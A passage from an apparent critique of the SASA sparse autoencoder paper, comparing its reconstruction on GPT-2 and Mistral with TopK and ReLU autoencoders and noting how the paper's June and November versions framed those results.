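On GPT-2, SASA reconstructs slightly worse with half the columns and half the training data. On Mistral it reconstructs better, even though it also has fewer than a third as many active scalars. The Mistral result is SASA's best for reconstruction and the only one here in which a subspace design beats an ordinary autoencoder on a language model at a lower L0.

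Much of that advantage could come from dropping the L1 penalty, which shrinks activations. On GPT-2, an ordinary TopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, reaches a CE score of 99.2% with 12,288 columns and an L0 of 60. The published ReLU autoencoder reaches 98.0% with twice as many columns. If TopK improved on ReLU by a similar amount on Mistral, it would beat SASA there too.

The June version of the paper relied mainly on these published autoencoders for its reconstruction results. In it, Dalili and Mahdavi wrote that SASA matched or exceeded the standard autoencoders on both models, and took this as support for their claim that SASA needs less training data. But on GPT-2, SASA had a lower CE score and explained variance than the ReLU autoencoder, and on Mistral, the autoencoders differed in training loss and L0 as well as in the amount of data.

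The June version included a matched comparison on GPT-2, but its table gave explained variance and no CE scores. SASA explained 98.9% of the variance, while TopK and BatchTopK explained 99.3%, so SASA left about 1.6 times as much unexplained. This gap is smaller than the one in the later CE scores. Three other designs, including the ReLU autoencoder, explained 100.0%. They probably had many more active latents, but the table did not list L0. The November version added the matched CE scores, and according to its abstract, SASA's lower family absorption and better member prediction come with worse reconstruction.
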